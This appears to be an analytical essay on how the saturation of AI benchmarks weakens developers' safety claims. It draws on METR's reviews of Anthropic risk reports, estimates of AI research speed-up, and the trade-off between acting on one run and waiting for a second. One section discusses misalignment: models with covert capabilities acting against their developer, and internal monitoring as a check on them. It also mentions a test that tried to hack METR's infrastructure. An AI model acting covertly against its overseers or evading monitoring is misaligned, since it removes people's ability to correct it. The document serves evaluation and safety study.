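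In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. The results fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic shared a little evidence that supported this. The model also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. The open-ended task thus helped to rule out a capability, although METR said it would need more time, tests and information to be confident.

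To assess Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days of access to the model, which it used to run a few tests of its own, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. The 212 scores may well show whether the model is on trend, but any saturated benchmarks among them can't help set an upper bound on its capabilities.

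METR (2026) had listed a similar mixture of evidence in its June progress report: eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own infrastructure, public information about AI's performance, and "noteworthy absences of evidence".

Anthropic began to rely more on estimates of how much AI was speeding up its own work. Its public August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and kept the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) describes a security reader's view that Anthropic now held this rating with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

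*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

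Nobody can measure this kind of acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that they seemed to have crossed it.

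The warning was not early by that time, because the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in late September. If the alert level had been 1.5, Anthropic would have had a clear answer by then, but people would probably have had the same argument about small decimal differences some months earlier.

### When safety depends on weakness

Saturation also affects judgments that seem to be about a model's behaviour. In another part of its August report, Anthropic considers misalignment, the possibility that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from it as low.

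Anthropic argues first that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The rest of its case depends largely on what it knows about the models' behaviour, including an alignment assessment, and on measures to limit harm, such as monitoring the models' use inside the company.

A claim about what models can't do requires an upper bound on their abilities, which saturated tests can't provide. Anthropic's report lists related limitations. The company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If capabilities did change suddenly, a low rating that was correct in July could be wrong for the next model, even if that model's behaviour in tests looked the same.

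In October, METR provided an outside check on this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The check was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

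### Surveys, forecasts, audits and trials

The main alternatives to a saturated benchmark differ widely in how long they take and how much outsiders can trust them. The times and costs in the table are approximate.

| Method | Time | Cost | Use in ruling a capability out | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Days | Very low | Weak | Staff have a stake in the answer and may misjudge AI's help |
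| Expert forecast | Days to weeks | Low | Weak | Forecasters may lack inside information |
| Open-world run | Days to weeks | Under $100 to about $50,000 | Weak, unless there are many failures | One result from one set-up |
| Outside audit | Weeks to months | High, mostly in experts' time | Fairly good, with enough access | The developer controls access and redactions |
| Uplift study | Months | High | Good for large effects | The models may be out of date by the end |
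| New, harder benchmark | Months | $1 million or more with human timings | Good until it saturates | It may saturate before it is finished |

Surveying more people fixes only part of the problem. When METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, but METR had reasons to doubt the effect was that large. An anonymous survey with finer answer options would be better than the one for Opus 4.6, but outsiders would still have to trust employees' judgment of their own company's product.

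Even forecasters who know the field well have recently underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The next month, Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic either. Forecasts that underestimate progress are a poor basis for ruling out dangerous capabilities.

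Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do something harmful, which is what matters most. But they are slow, as the laboratory trial in biology was, so developers can use them to check earlier judgments but rarely to decide whether to release a new model.

Outside audits are probably the best substitute for that decision, because auditors can see unreleased models and internal data. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from mid-February to mid-March 2026. In the autumn, METR did a much deeper audit of Anthropic, in which it interviewed staff and saw training compute data, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

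The public saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered. Readers therefore have to trust METR, which has less reason than Anthropic to play down the danger but depends on developers for continued access.

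Open-world runs are fast and easy to understand, and outsiders can do them without anyone's permission once a model is public. They are best used as warnings. If a developer assumes in a risk report that agents can't do a task, one run in which an agent does it is enough to show that the assumption needs re-examining.

### Acting on one run or waiting for another

If an agent completes a dangerous task once in a convincing test, the developer can add safeguards immediately or wait until someone repeats the result. Safeguards added because of a fluke lose the developer sales, block legitimate users and make people less likely to believe the next warning. But if the result was real, attackers may use the capability while the developer waits.

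An invented example shows how much a second run is worth. Say there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model could do the task reliably, meaning 80% of the time. Otherwise, it would succeed only 5% of the time, through luck or help that nobody noticed. After one success, the probability that the model is reliable is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

A second independent success raises this to 97%, while a failure on the second run lowers it to 27%.

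Now suppose that safeguards cost $5 million a month, and that a reliable model without them would cause $30 million of harm a month on average. The safeguards are worth having whenever the probability that the model is reliable is above 5/30, or about 17%. The developer should therefore add them after the first success and keep them even if the second run fails. If the safeguards cost $25 million a month, the threshold would be about 83%, and it would make sense to wait for the second run.

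For most dangerous capabilities, the harm is much harder to estimate than the cost of safeguards, so the 17% gives a false impression of precision. Whether the developer can reverse a decision also matters. It can remove safeguards if a result turns out to be a fluke, and Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards on one public model in 2026. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A developer about to publish weights therefore has much more reason to act on a single run than a developer that offers the model only through its own service.

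Developers have sometimes acted before they were certain a model was dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons, although it hadn't shown that the model could. It also restricted Mythos Preview based on its own tests, and the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks soon independently supported that choice. In both cases, Anthropic could add the safeguards first and continue testing afterwards, which avoids many of the downsides of waiting.

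Acting early helps only if the safeguards work. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that 133 million contractor chats ran with the filters off.
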